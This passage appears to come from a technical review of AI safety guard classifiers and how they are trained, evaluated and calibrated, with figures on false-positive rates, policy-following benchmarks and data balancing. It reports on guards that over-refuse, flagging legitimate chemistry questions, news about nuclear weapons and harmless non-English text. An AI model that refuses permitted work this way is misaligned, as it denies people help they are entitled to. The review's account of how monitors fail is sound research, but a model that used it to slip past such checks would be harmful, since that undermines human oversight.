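| Harmless test material | Flagged by the classifiers |
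|---|---:|
| Ordinary Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% (additional refusals) |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.50% |
| User conversations about chemistry | 3.4% (additional refusals) |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26.05% |

Most of the chemistry on the harmless list is everyday, industrial or school chemistry, so advanced questions may have been too different from it. Sharma and colleagues instead attribute the errors to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry, and larger classifiers generally made fewer of them. Either way, a chemist would have found this guard much more irritating than you would expect from the 0.38% figure.

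### HaloGuard: writing both sides first

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, applies the same idea to harm in general and includes the neighbours in the specification. Before generating any data, Astroware wrote 29 harmful policies and 17 harmless ones, with 2,940 subcategories in total. For each harmful subcategory, it recorded the words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and the legitimate requests that a guard would most easily mistake for harmful ones. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and the legitimate requests include questions about fire investigation.

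Every harmful subcategory then gets a harmless counterpart on the same topic, with similar vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, such as legal, historical or forensic research. If a counterpart is missing, the software that builds the dataset reports an error. The dataset has 1.26 million prompts, of which about 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a boundary, and 17% are ordinary requests.

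Examples this close to the boundary can make the classifier worse if their labels are wrong. Sharma and colleagues left one set of generated "benign" prompts out of their later version because the prompts were too similar to the harmful topics and made the training data noisy. Astroware tries to prevent this by fixing the purpose of each counterpart in advance and telling the generator to leave out operational detail. But it may still take a specialist to know which details about nuclear weapons are operational.

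On seven public benchmarks, the smaller version of HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9 out of 100. The best of the other open guards tested had 7 billion parameters and scored 87.0. HaloGuard flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. These are good results for such a small model, but the main experiments don't include a version trained without the paired examples, so the pairs, the detailed taxonomy and the amount of data could each explain the improvement. It's also hard to tell from the averages how well the model handles any one category.

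Astroware then checked 1,420 errors against its own policies and concluded that about half were mistakes in the benchmarks. For example, one benchmark had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Correcting these labels lowered the share of missed harmful prompts from 9.5% to 3.1%. Astroware found almost no benchmark mistakes among the false positives. Many of the corrections may be right, but Astroware made them using the same policies it had used to train the guard, which favours the guard.

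HaloGuard did much worse in some languages. In an early version, Astroware had translated only the harmful examples, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Astroware then translated both the harmful examples and their harmless counterparts into 46 languages. On a multilingual test, the smaller model still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in the Indic group and 62.7% in the Southeast Asian group, compared with 22.1% in English. The 4-billion-parameter version was only somewhat better, at 60.7% and 52.6%. (The overall averages are consistent with Hindi and Thai being the only languages tested in those two groups, so results for the others could be better or worse.) Translating both kinds of examples from a careful English specification was not enough to reproduce the boundary in those languages.

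### Why rare harms produce so many false alarms

The number of false alarms for each true detection depends on how rare the harm is in real traffic. Let π be the share of chats that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate:

false alarms per true detection = f × (1 − π) ÷ (d × π)

Suppose one chat in 100,000 is an attempt to develop a nuclear weapon. This figure is invented, and the true one may well be lower. The nuclear classifier has a detection rate of 94.8% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so 100,000 chats would produce an average of 0.948 true detections and about 100 false alarms. Less than 1% of flagged chats would be real attempts.

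The table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates. The last column gives the number of benign tests a developer would need to run without a single false positive to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than the listed rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms per true detection | Benign tests needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.5% | about 3,700 | 85 |
| 2% | about 2,100 | 150 |
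| 0.1% | about 105 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 11 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | about 1 | 300,000 |

The first row overstates the nuclear classifier's false alarms. The benign test prompts were about nuclear subjects, but nearly all real chats are about something else and should be easier to recognise as harmless. If 100 of the 100,000 chats concerned nuclear subjects and the classifier flagged no others, a 3.5% rate would produce three or four false alarms. Flagging even 0.1% of the other 99,900 chats would add about 100 more.

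A developer therefore has to measure two rates, one for chats close to the boundary and one for ordinary traffic. The first requires carefully labelled examples, which are scarce. To measure the second, the developer can run the classifier on a large random sample and count the flags. This sample needs hardly any labelling, because real attempts are so rare that nearly every flag will be a false alarm.

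Anthropic has run its nuclear classifier on part of Claude's traffic as an experimental monitor. It reports that the classifier performed well but gives no detection or false positive rate for this traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about the news, a subject the synthetic prompts apparently hadn't prepared it for.

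A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. A check like this can greatly reduce the ratio of false alarms to true detections. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true detections, the ratio would fall from 105:1 to about 1.1:1. These percentages are also invented, and the check would help much less if it tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier.

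The classifier's one published success on live traffic was flagging deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test, because nobody had written the prompts for this classifier. But Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts there were, and people trying to build a weapon would probably be less obvious.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the system does next. If a flag only sends a chat for further review, it takes some computing or staff time, and perhaps some of the user's privacy. If it blocks the answer, a student or an engineer loses help with legitimate work. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design that uses this difference. A detector that needs very little computing power monitors Claude's internal activations in every exchange and passes suspicious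 exchanges to a stronger classifier. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because each one only triggers another check. The new system adds about 1% to computing use, compared with 23.7% for the chemical weapons version from 2025, and refuses far fewer harmless requests.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the project is security theatre. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* summarises her argument that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a classifier to stop Claude from revealing nuclear secrets is pointless if Claude never had access to them. The same reasoning casts doubt on the year of testing behind the indicators, because specialists who question a model that knows no secrets may learn little about what a dangerous model would reveal.

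This is a strong objection to treating the 94.8% as a measure of safety. The figure is the share of concerning prompts the classifier recognised, and nobody has shown that answers to those prompts would have brought anyone closer to a weapon.

The objection is weaker against the indicators themselves. The classifier has to recognise what a user is trying to do, which it can do whether or not Claude knows the answer. NNSA's staff have secret knowledge, and they could use it to choose indicators without revealing it. The list of indicators could therefore be good even if Claude had nothing dangerous to tell them. But outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic's account does not include the list.

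Harm may not require secret training data either. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government then classified his work. A model trained on public text might similarly help someone assemble information that is more dangerous in combination. A paper design is still far from a weapon, though, because the builder would also need the nuclear material.

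Part of Anthropic's argument is that it wants to watch for dangerous nuclear knowledge as models become more capable. On that view, it makes sense to build the classifier before it is needed. Some of Khlaaf's other work supports this concern. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) warn that AI companies are seeking sensitive nuclear data for work such as reactor licensing. They argue that models trained on such data could acquire nuclear capabilities because power plants and weapons require such similar knowledge. Khlaaf's objection depends on Claude not knowing nuclear secrets, which might then not be true of later models. But Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that attackers can bypass any guardrail, so they would rather keep the data away from models than rely on a classifier to contain it.

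## gpt-oss-safeguard: classifying from a written policy

Anthropic used written descriptions to generate training data for its weapons classifiers. A developer can also put the description in a guard model's prompt each time it checks a request, which adds a harm category without any training. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight guard models built for this. They do well on familiar kinds of harm, but tests from 2026 show that many such guards fail when a policy is complicated or unfamiliar.

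### Meta's Few-Shot Learner

Meta tried an early form of the idea on Facebook and Instagram. Its *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021) describes Few-Shot Learner, which treats classification as entailment. The system adds a sentence such as "This is hate speech" to a post, and the model judges whether the sentence follows from the post. For "Vaccine or DNA changer?", one of Meta's examples of a post that older systems might miss, the added sentence could be "This discourages vaccination." Because the model chooses between the same two answers for every category, a new category requires only a new sentence, whereas an ordinary classifier needs a new output and examples to train it.

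Meta first trained the model on billions of general examples of language, then on posts it had labelled over the years as breaking its policies or coming close, and finally on condensed text explaining the new policy. Developers could give the model only a policy description, add fewer than 50 examples to the input, or fine-tune it on a small dataset. Even when a new policy had no labelled examples, the model had already been trained on many posts labelled under older policies.

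Meta claimed that the system could start enforcing a new rule in about six weeks, compared with up to six months for a traditional system, according to Neowin's *Meta's new few-shot learner can detect misinformation with fewer or no examples*. Neither of Meta's announcements gives detection or false positive rates for new rules. Meta credited the system with helping to reduce hate speech, but Meta's *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* also credits existing classifiers and changes to the News Feed, so the system's contribution is unknown. Meta also cautioned that AI was still far from understanding dozens of pages of policy and knowing exactly how to enforce them.

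### From a policy to a label

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier never receives the policy behind its labels and has to infer it from thousands of examples. gpt-oss-safeguard takes both the policy and the content as input. It first writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives a label in the format the policy specifies. The developer decides what to do with the label, such as blocking the request or sending it to a person.

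OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained the model by reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. Adapting to a new policy therefore still depends on labelled data, but the labels can come from policies other than the new one. This resembles meta-learning with each policy as a task, except that the model adapts by reasoning about the new policy, without changing its parameters.

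OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. Suppose a birdwatching forum wants to stop people from disturbing nests. Its policy might say:

- **Instructions:** Return 1 if the post breaks this policy and 0 if it does not.
- **Definitions:** A nest location is any detail that would let a reader walk to the nest.
- **Criteria:** A post breaks the policy if it gives the location of an active nest. Naming only the county is acceptable.
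- **Examples:** "Kingfisher nest under the mill bridge, left bank" is 1. "Kingfishers are nesting in Kent again" is 0.

A nature reserve then starts inviting visitors to see its ospreys, and the forum adds an exception: "A post may give the location of a nest that a reserve has invited the public to visit." The table shows the correct labels before and after the change.

| Post | Original policy | With the exception |
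|---|---:|---:|
| "The reserve has invited everyone to see its osprey nest. It's in the tall pine opposite the hide." | 1 | 0 |
| "The reserve has invited everyone to see its osprey nest. I found a second nest in the oak behind the car park." | 1 | 1 |
| "Ospreys are nesting in the county again." | 0 | 0 |

For the first post, the guard should reason that the pine is a nest location but that the exception applies because the reserve has invited people to visit it. The second post starts with the same invitation, which doesn't cover the nest in the oak. A guard that reacted only to the words "reserve" and "invited" would wrongly allow the second post.

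The guide suggests four to six short examples close to the boundary. A developer with only five real nuclear requests could invent examples for the policy and keep the real ones for testing. OpenAI also advises against vague words such as "usually" and recommends stating which rule applies when two conflict. In early testing, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, although the guards can handle about 10,000.

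### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the gpt-oss-safeguard models with Safety Reasoner, GPT-5-thinking and the general gpt-oss models they are based on. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
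| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

For the first column, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model's labels were right for every policy, so a model that got nine out of ten right scored nothing for that item. If a model has the same accuracy a on each of k policies, and its errors are independent, then:

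multi-policy accuracy = aᵏ

OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used. If it used ten, 46.3% would correspond to 92.6% accuracy on each policy, and GPT-5-thinking's 43.2% to 92.0%, so the three-point lead would be about 0.6 points per policy. This conversion is rough because real errors tend to cluster on difficult items, but it explains how a usable guard can score below 50%.

The larger guard uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, so matching GPT-5-thinking is impressive. Training on policy labelling helped, since gpt-oss-120b scored 32.5% without it. But OpenAI doesn't say whether any test policies also appeared in training. The score also combines missed harm with false alarms and isn't broken down by policy, so the guard could fail on a rare category without the score showing it.

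The two public test sets cover familiar harms. Markov and colleagues released the first with OpenAI's original moderation classifier, and the second, ToxicChat, contains real users' messages to a chatbot. On these sets, gpt-oss-safeguard beat the general gpt-oss models by two to four points, and GPT-5-thinking did slightly better than either safeguard model on ToxicChat.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than a guard reasoning from a policy, but doesn't say by how much. It suggests training such a classifier for more complex risks. A developer with five examples can't do this, but may be able to after collecting more.

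Reasoning about every message is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses a two-stage check like Anthropic's, in which small classifiers flag anything on the subject and Safety Reasoner reviews only what they flag. If the small classifiers don't recognise the subject of a new kind of harm, editing the policy will make no difference, because those messages won't reach Safety Reasoner.

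Training the guards to apply policies did not make them better at refusing. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard as a chat model, a use it advises against, on difficult conversations in 11 harm categories. On average, 85.0% of the larger version's answers were safe, compared with 88.2% for gpt-oss-120b, and it did worse in nine of the 11 categories. OpenAI uses separate training, which it calls deliberative alignment, to teach its main reasoning models its safety policies.

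### SafeVision: new categories of image

In *SAFEVISION*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an image guard could handle eight categories missing from its training taxonomy: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. They gave each guard a written policy and four text demonstrations based on the category definitions, with no example images. A developer could use the same method for images it cannot legally possess.

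The 8-billion-parameter version of SafeVision did about as well as GPT-4o and far better than two specialised guards, LLaVAGuard and Llama Guard 3. Xu and colleagues trained it on six different questions and answers per image, because training on one repeated format tends to damage a model's ability to follow policies.

They also varied the number of demonstrations from none to ten. SafeVision did best with four and got worse with many more, perhaps because it focused too narrowly on the examples. The number made little difference to GPT-4o. A 2-billion-parameter version of SafeVision did poorly with any number of demonstrations, because it kept applying the categories from its training even when the prompt defined new ones.

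Some of the eight categories were not entirely new, because guns, cocaine, blood and fire overlap with SafeVision's training categories for weapons and substance abuse, violence, and disasters. Gambling and cults are better tests of a new category, though any large model has learned about both from ordinary text and images.

### PolicyShiftBench: the same image under different policies

A guard can label most harmful images correctly without using the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to detect this, PolicyShiftBench, in which the same image is acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another. For example, a medical education site might allow nudity in a clinical photograph, while a family site forbids all nudity. The benchmark has 265 images, 28 policies and 2,000 image-policy pairs.

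Its main measure, the policy shift score, uses pairs of policies that require opposite labels for the same image. A guard gets credit for a pair only if both of its labels are correct. A guard that gives each image the same label under every policy therefore scores 0. Random guessing gets both labels right a quarter of the time, so it scores about 25.

F1 doesn't show this difference. If half the combinations are violations, a guard that blocks everything has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 67%. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised guard, had an F1 of 59.2 but a policy shift score of 3.2. The guard that Piao and colleagues had designed for changing policies scored 51.0 and 4.0. Both did far worse than random guessing on the pairs, so their labels must have depended mostly on the image. Larger general models had higher policy shift scores, with GPT-5.4 at 45.5 and Gemini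 3 Flash at 50.6.

Song and colleagues then trained their own guard, PolicyShiftGuard, on matched pairs. Each pair has the same image and risk category, with one policy that blocks the image and one that permits it. The training penalises the guard unless its score for blocking is higher under the first policy by at least a margin m:

pair loss = max(0, m − [score under the blocking policy − score under the permitting policy])

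If m is 1, scores of 2.0 and 1.8 give a loss of 0.8 because they differ by only 0.2, even if the guard's label is correct under one of the policies. Scores of 2.5 and 0.5 differ by 2.0, so they give no loss. A guard can't lower this loss by learning that an image looks dangerous, because that would raise both scores equally.

Training raised the 7-billion-parameter version's average F1 from 20.6 to 76.9 and its policy shift score from 4.8 to 72.1. When Song and colleagues trained on the same kind of examples without the pair loss, F1 was 59.2, so the extra data alone did not produce all of the improvement.

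PolicyShiftGuard's F1 fell from 86.8 on familiar policies to 67.0 on policies held out of training, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.2. Its policy shift score on the held-out policies was still higher than Gemini's, at 70.4 compared with 55.9. The specialised training thus taught the guard to respond to changes in a policy, but a general model labelled more of the images correctly under unfamiliar policies.

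### When training on policies carries over

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how far training on policies extends. Their guard, UniGuard, has only 0.6 billion parameters. They first trained it on 1,000 safety cases, rewriting each as a request, a conversation or a record of an AI agent's actions, among other formats. They then added examples from the training set of PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether an agent's actions break a given policy.

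| Training | PolicyGuardBench (F1) | DynaBench (F1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original guard | 4.26 | 56.67 |
| Safety cases in several formats | 64.78 | 74.93 |
| The same, plus PolicyGuardBench policies | 70.26 | 75.32 |

The added policies raised F1 by 5.5 points on PolicyGuardBench, whose test policies come from the same domain, but by only 0.4 on DynaBench, which has very different rules, such as never using emojis. Training a guard on existing policies may therefore help little with a policy from another field.

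The first stage produced the larger improvement, although it included no custom policies. The original guard was trained on requests and answers, and it seems to have failed on PolicyGuardBench partly because its training hadn't included records of agents' actions. A low score on a policy benchmark can therefore reflect an unfamiliar format as well as difficulty applying the policy.

Reasoning may help a guard model apply a policy that departs from its usual definition of harm. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) compares two versions of an 8-billion-parameter guard trained on the same data, one with reasoning and one without. On CoSA, a test in which the policy may allow normally forbidden content, such as slurs in a game, the reasoning version scored an F1 of 0.882, against 0.818 for the other. On DynaGuardrail, which includes rules against giving financial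 and tax advice, the two were nearly equal, at 0.876 and 0.871. The reasoning version still scored 0.860 on CoSA when trained on only 500 examples, though these covered harm in general.

Song and colleagues found the opposite on images. Their 7-billion-parameter guard had an average F1 of 64.6 when trained to reason before answering, compared with 76.9 when trained to answer at once. But reasoning did help Qwen3.5-35B, a general model that they had not trained. It raised the model's policy shift score from 18.6 to 29.8, though it also increased the time per image from about 0.1 seconds to 13. The benefit of reasoning may therefore depend on how the developer trains the guard, as well as on the policy.

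### Exceptions and unfamiliar concepts

Real policies can have dozens of rules that affect one another. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well guards handle such policies, using 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first has about 16 separate rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29. The third has about 33 rules, all written in terms of fictional concepts that only the policy defines, so the guard can't rely on what it already knows about safety categories.

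The table shows how often two models identified exactly the right set of broken rules. In the one-rule-at-a-time test, Zhang and colleagues asked about each rule separately and supplied only the relevant parts of the policy.

| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions | With fictional concepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
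| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

gpt-oss-safeguard almost never got a whole policy with exceptions exactly right, but it did so 42.3% of the time when it judged one rule at a time. It could apply most of the rules, then, but couldn't work out how all of them fitted together. Splitting the policy up has a cost, because 33 rules take 33 checks instead of one. Some newer guards work this way by design. To apply Bluesky's policy with Shieldstral, Majumdar and colleagues asked it ten separate questions about each post, one for each harm label.

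Many errors with exceptions resembled the mistake with the second osprey post. The model applied the exception because of a phrase that seemed to trigger it, despite other details showing that it didn't apply. With separate rules, models sometimes counted a statement against the chatbot even though the chatbot had only quoted or denied it.

The fictional concepts come closest to a harm category that is new to the model. Even when gpt-oss-safeguard applied one rule at a time, its score fell from 42.3% to 8.0%. Under the formula for multi-policy accuracy, that would correspond to a fall from about 97% to 93% on each rule. The guard would still have judged most rules correctly, but its error rate would have more than doubled. The policy contained all the definitions the guard needed. This suggests that the guard relies partly on concepts it learned in earlier training, and that a written policy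 works less well when it also has to introduce new ones.

Exact matching also magnifies the effect of any mistakes in the benchmark's labels. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the labels. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked. If 2% of the labels were wrong, a perfect guard would match all 33 labels only about half the time.

### Newer guards and the work of writing policies

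Guards released in 2026 focus more on handling policies that change. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard for text and images that is trained on the same content labelled differently under different rules, much as PolicyShiftGuard is. The guard can answer immediately when its confidence is high and go through the rules one by one when it is low, which would take less computation than reasoning about every message.

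*AdaGuard* (October 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter guard that reasons about some policies and answers directly under others. On a test with changing policies, it scored 88.2, higher than any other dedicated guard in the comparison. Gemma 4 26B, a much larger general model with no guard training, scored 88.8. Across all the tests, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was slightly ahead, with an F1 of 90.5 compared with 90.3 for both AdaGuard and Gemma. A general model with a good policy in its prompt may therefore be as useful as a specialised guard for a developer that can afford to run it.

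Someone still has to write the policy. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, because this takes both subject knowledge and AI expertise. It published ready-made policies for six kinds of risk to teenagers. The one on dangerous activities permits a question about why a viral challenge is harmful, but forbids encouraging someone to try it.

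Writing the policy can be harder for a rare category. If only a few specialists understand the harm, they have to define the boundary themselves, and they can't include classified details in a prompt that the developer's staff can read. If the harm is new, nobody may know yet which exceptions the policy needs, and the developer may have to learn them from users' reports of the guard's mistakes.

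## GuardZoo and RouteGuard: interference when categories are uneven

A developer usually wants one guard to cover a new harm category as well as the old ones. But the common categories supply nearly all the training examples, so training on them can lower the guard's performance on a rare category. This is called interference. Adding a category can also lower performance on the categories the guard learned earlier, which is called forgetting. To address these problems, developers can change how often each category appears in training, or train separate guards for different kinds of harm.

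### How a common category can crowd out a rare one

Suppose a model has only two parameters. Training examples about fraud, a common category, push them in the direction c = (1, 0). Examples about nuclear weapons, a rare category, push them in the direction r = (−0.5, 0.866). Both are unit vectors, and the angle between them is 120 degrees.

If 95% of the examples are about fraud, the combined step is:

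0.95c + 0.05r = (0.925, 0.043)

The dot product of this step with a category's own direction shows how the step affects that category. A positive value means the guard improves. For nuclear weapons, the value is:

0.925 × (−0.5) + 0.043 × 0.866 = −0.425

The step therefore makes the guard worse at nuclear weapons, even though the training data include nuclear examples. If the two categories had equal shares of the data, the value would be +0.25 for both. If p is the share of nuclear examples, the value for nuclear weapons is 1.5p − 0.5, so the guard improves at that category only if nuclear examples make up more than a third of the data.

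In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two gradients conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. They note that conflict alone is not harmful, since the averaged step still lowers the total loss. They expect damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, because the step then helps the dominant task less than the gradient predicts and hurts the other task more. A rare category easily creates this difference in size, because its small share of the data shrinks its gradient.

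Their method, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with another. If gᵢ · gⱼ is negative, it makes this replacement:

gᵢ ← gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ ÷ ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ

In the example, the fraud contribution changes from (0.95, 0) to (0.713, 0.411), which is perpendicular to r. The nuclear contribution becomes (0, 0.043). The new step is (0.713, 0.455), and its dot product with r is about +0.04. The guard now improves on nuclear weapons, but only about 15% as fast as with equal shares.

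A developer could have got the same direction by changing the mix of examples. The step in the example equals 0.975c + 0.525r, which is a 65:35 mix with a larger step size. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that PCGrad amounts to rescaling each task's loss at every step. PCGrad finds the mix automatically, but it needs a separate gradient for each category. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) states that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its success depends on projecting the gradients in random order. This suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

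Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest test on refusals in *SafeGrad*. They fine-tuned chat models on a user's data while trying to preserve the models' refusals. When the user's data were harmless, the cosine between the user's gradient and the safety gradient was 0.02, so the two hardly affected each other. When all the data were harmful, the cosine fell to −0.16. SafeGrad projected only the user's gradient when the two conflicted, leaving the safety gradient unchanged. When a quarter of the data were harmful, the model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of test prompts, compared with 37.5% when the developer mixed in refusals, as Bianchi and colleagues had done. Accuracy on the user's task was about half a point lower on average.

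SafeGrad also trained the model to match the original model's answers, so the projection may not explain the whole difference. SafeGrad protects refusals the model already has, so it doesn't show how to add a category. The measured conflict was also much milder, with a cosine of −0.16 compared with −0.5 in the two-parameter example. At −0.16, with gradients of equal length, a rare category would improve once it made up about 14% of the data.

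PCGrad has had mixed results in ordinary fine-tuning. In *GRAIN* (2026), it lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on medical questions from 72.6% to 66.4% and raised another's from 46.1% to 69.9%. Without PCGrad, the second model's results varied widely between runs, so the method may mostly have made training steadier. The experiment grouped examples at random rather than by subject, so it is a poor test of conflict between categories.

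### Sampling and weighting

Most developers of guards adjust the data instead of the gradients. Let nᵢ be the number of examples in category i, N the total and K the number of categories. Balanced sampling draws every category equally often, with probability 1/K. Temperature sampling allows anything between this and the natural mix:

pᵢ = nᵢ^(1/τ) ÷ Σⱼ nⱼ^(1/τ)

At τ = 1, each category appears in proportion to its size. As τ rises, the shares become more equal. At τ = 2, they are proportional to the square roots of the category sizes, which is the rule OpenAI used to pool groups of examples for its moderation classifier. The table applies temperature sampling to the fraud and nuclear example.

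| Method | Nuclear share | Effect on nuclear | Effect on fraud |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural mix (τ = 1) | 5.0% | −0.43 | 0.93 |
| τ = 2 | 18.7% | −0.22 | 0.72 |
| τ = 5 | 35.7% | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Balanced sampling | 50.0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| PCGrad on the natural mix | 5.0% | 0.04 | 0.71 |

Inverse-frequency weighting keeps the natural mix but multiplies the loss on each example by a weight:

wᵢ = N ÷ (K × nᵢ)

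A nuclear example gets a weight of 10, and a fraud example gets about 0.53. If an example belongs to several categories, the developer has to decide which category's count to use. *PVminerLLM2* (2026), a system that extracts information from what patients write, bases the weight on the rarest label and in practice uses a smoother version of the formula.

Sampling and weighting give the same result if every training step uses the whole dataset, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Upsample or Upweight?*. They differ in real training, which uses small batches. Weighting keeps the natural mix, so about 36% of batches of 20 would contain no nuclear examples. In the rest, each nuclear example would count 19 times as much as a fraud example, so the direction of training would change sharply from batch to batch. Balanced sampling would put about ten nuclear examples in every batch.

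Li and colleagues tested this on machine translation, with 40 million or more sentence pairs for the common language and 600,000 for Romanian. Sampling gave steadier gradients and faster learning than the equivalent weights. But in runs pairing Romanian with French, heavy oversampling made the model overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. They got better results by starting at τ = 5 and switching to τ = 1 halfway through. They also tested this schedule on more languages, even the smallest of which had 76,000 sentence pairs. Compared with the natural mix, it raised the average translation score by 3.1 points for the languages with the least data and lowered it by 0.2 for the largest.

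A safety category with five examples would overfit much sooner. If a common category has 10,000 examples, balanced sampling repeats each of the five 2,000 times for every pass through the common category. The model can memorise the five texts, and after that, more repetition adds almost nothing. Repetition also can't correct a biased sample. If four of the five nuclear requests are about uranium, they remain four-fifths of the nuclear examples at any sampling temperature. In the Rapid Response experiments, a guard also learned far less from repeated copies of an attack than from varied versions of it.

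Balancing can also make a guard's scores misleading. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, fine-tuned a guard on Taiwanese prompts and kept the share of unsafe ones at 7.18%, close to the rate in real conversations. Suppose they had trained it on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, and it gave a new prompt a score of 0.9. In balanced data, that means odds of 9 to 1 that the prompt is unsafe. The odds in real conversations are much lower:

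9 × (0.0718 ÷ 0.9282) ≈ 0.70

This is a probability of about 41%. A developer who balances the data therefore needs to adjust the threshold afterwards, or the guard will flag too many harmless requests.

### How much balancing helps

Balancing the classes made little difference in the most direct comparison. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents*, introduced TACOS, which sorts Korean queries to a medical chatbot into 21 classes, some of them unsafe. They trained five small language models on 500 queries per class, 10,500 in total, then trained the same models on 10,500 queries in the dataset's natural, very uneven mix.

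Accuracy and macro F1 were about the same for the balanced and uneven training sets, but the uneven set gave consistently better AUPRC. Doubling the uneven set to 21,000 queries improved every measure. One reason may be that balancing had removed useful examples of common classes. The two most frequent classes, medical questions and irrelevant requests, are easy to confuse. One model trained on balanced data recognised only 11 of 19 irrelevant requests and labelled three of the others as medical questions. When trained on the larger uneven set, it labelled no irrelevant requests as medical questions.

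But even the smallest class had about 500 queries in the full dataset, and probably up to 250 in the uneven training set. TACOS therefore shows that an uneven mix can work for a class with a few hundred examples, but it provides little evidence about a class with five.

Another TACOS experiment shows how extra data for one category can reduce accuracy on the rest. Seo and colleagues replaced 100 toxic queries in a single class with 900 in nine subclasses, such as profanity and hostility towards sexual minorities. The best model's accuracy on toxic queries rose from 93.4% to 97.8%, but its accuracy on everything else fell from 86.2% to 77.4%. They attribute the drop to the finer labels, but toxic queries had also grown from 5% of the training data to 31%, which could explain some or all of it.

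Developers of large guards balance their data anyway. *DT-Guard* sampled by risk category and dropped more than a quarter of the 1.12 million examples that had passed its label checks, aiming for a ratio of 5.5 safe to 4 unsafe to 0.5 borderline. Examples counted as borderline if a labelling model gave inconsistent answers when asked about them several times. The guard did better on average than larger ones, but none of the seven training variants compared in the paper changes the balance, so the effect of balancing is unknown.

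Weighting can also have no effect. *Comparing Importance Sampling Based Methods for Mitigating the Effect of Class Imbalance* (2024) multiplied the loss on rare classes by factors from 1.5 to 10 in image classifiers and found no significant change for any class. A large network may fit nearly all its training examples regardless of their weights, in which case changing the weights makes little difference.

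Weights can even move errors from one group to another. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated medical predictions for two groups of patients, using weights designed to make the outcome independent of group. When the smaller group really had more cases, reweighting caused about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 of its members, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Inverse-frequency weights serve a different purpose, but a developer who used the study's weights to make a guard flag two languages at similar rates could cause the same harm if one language really had more harmful requests.

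### Keeping old categories while adding new ones

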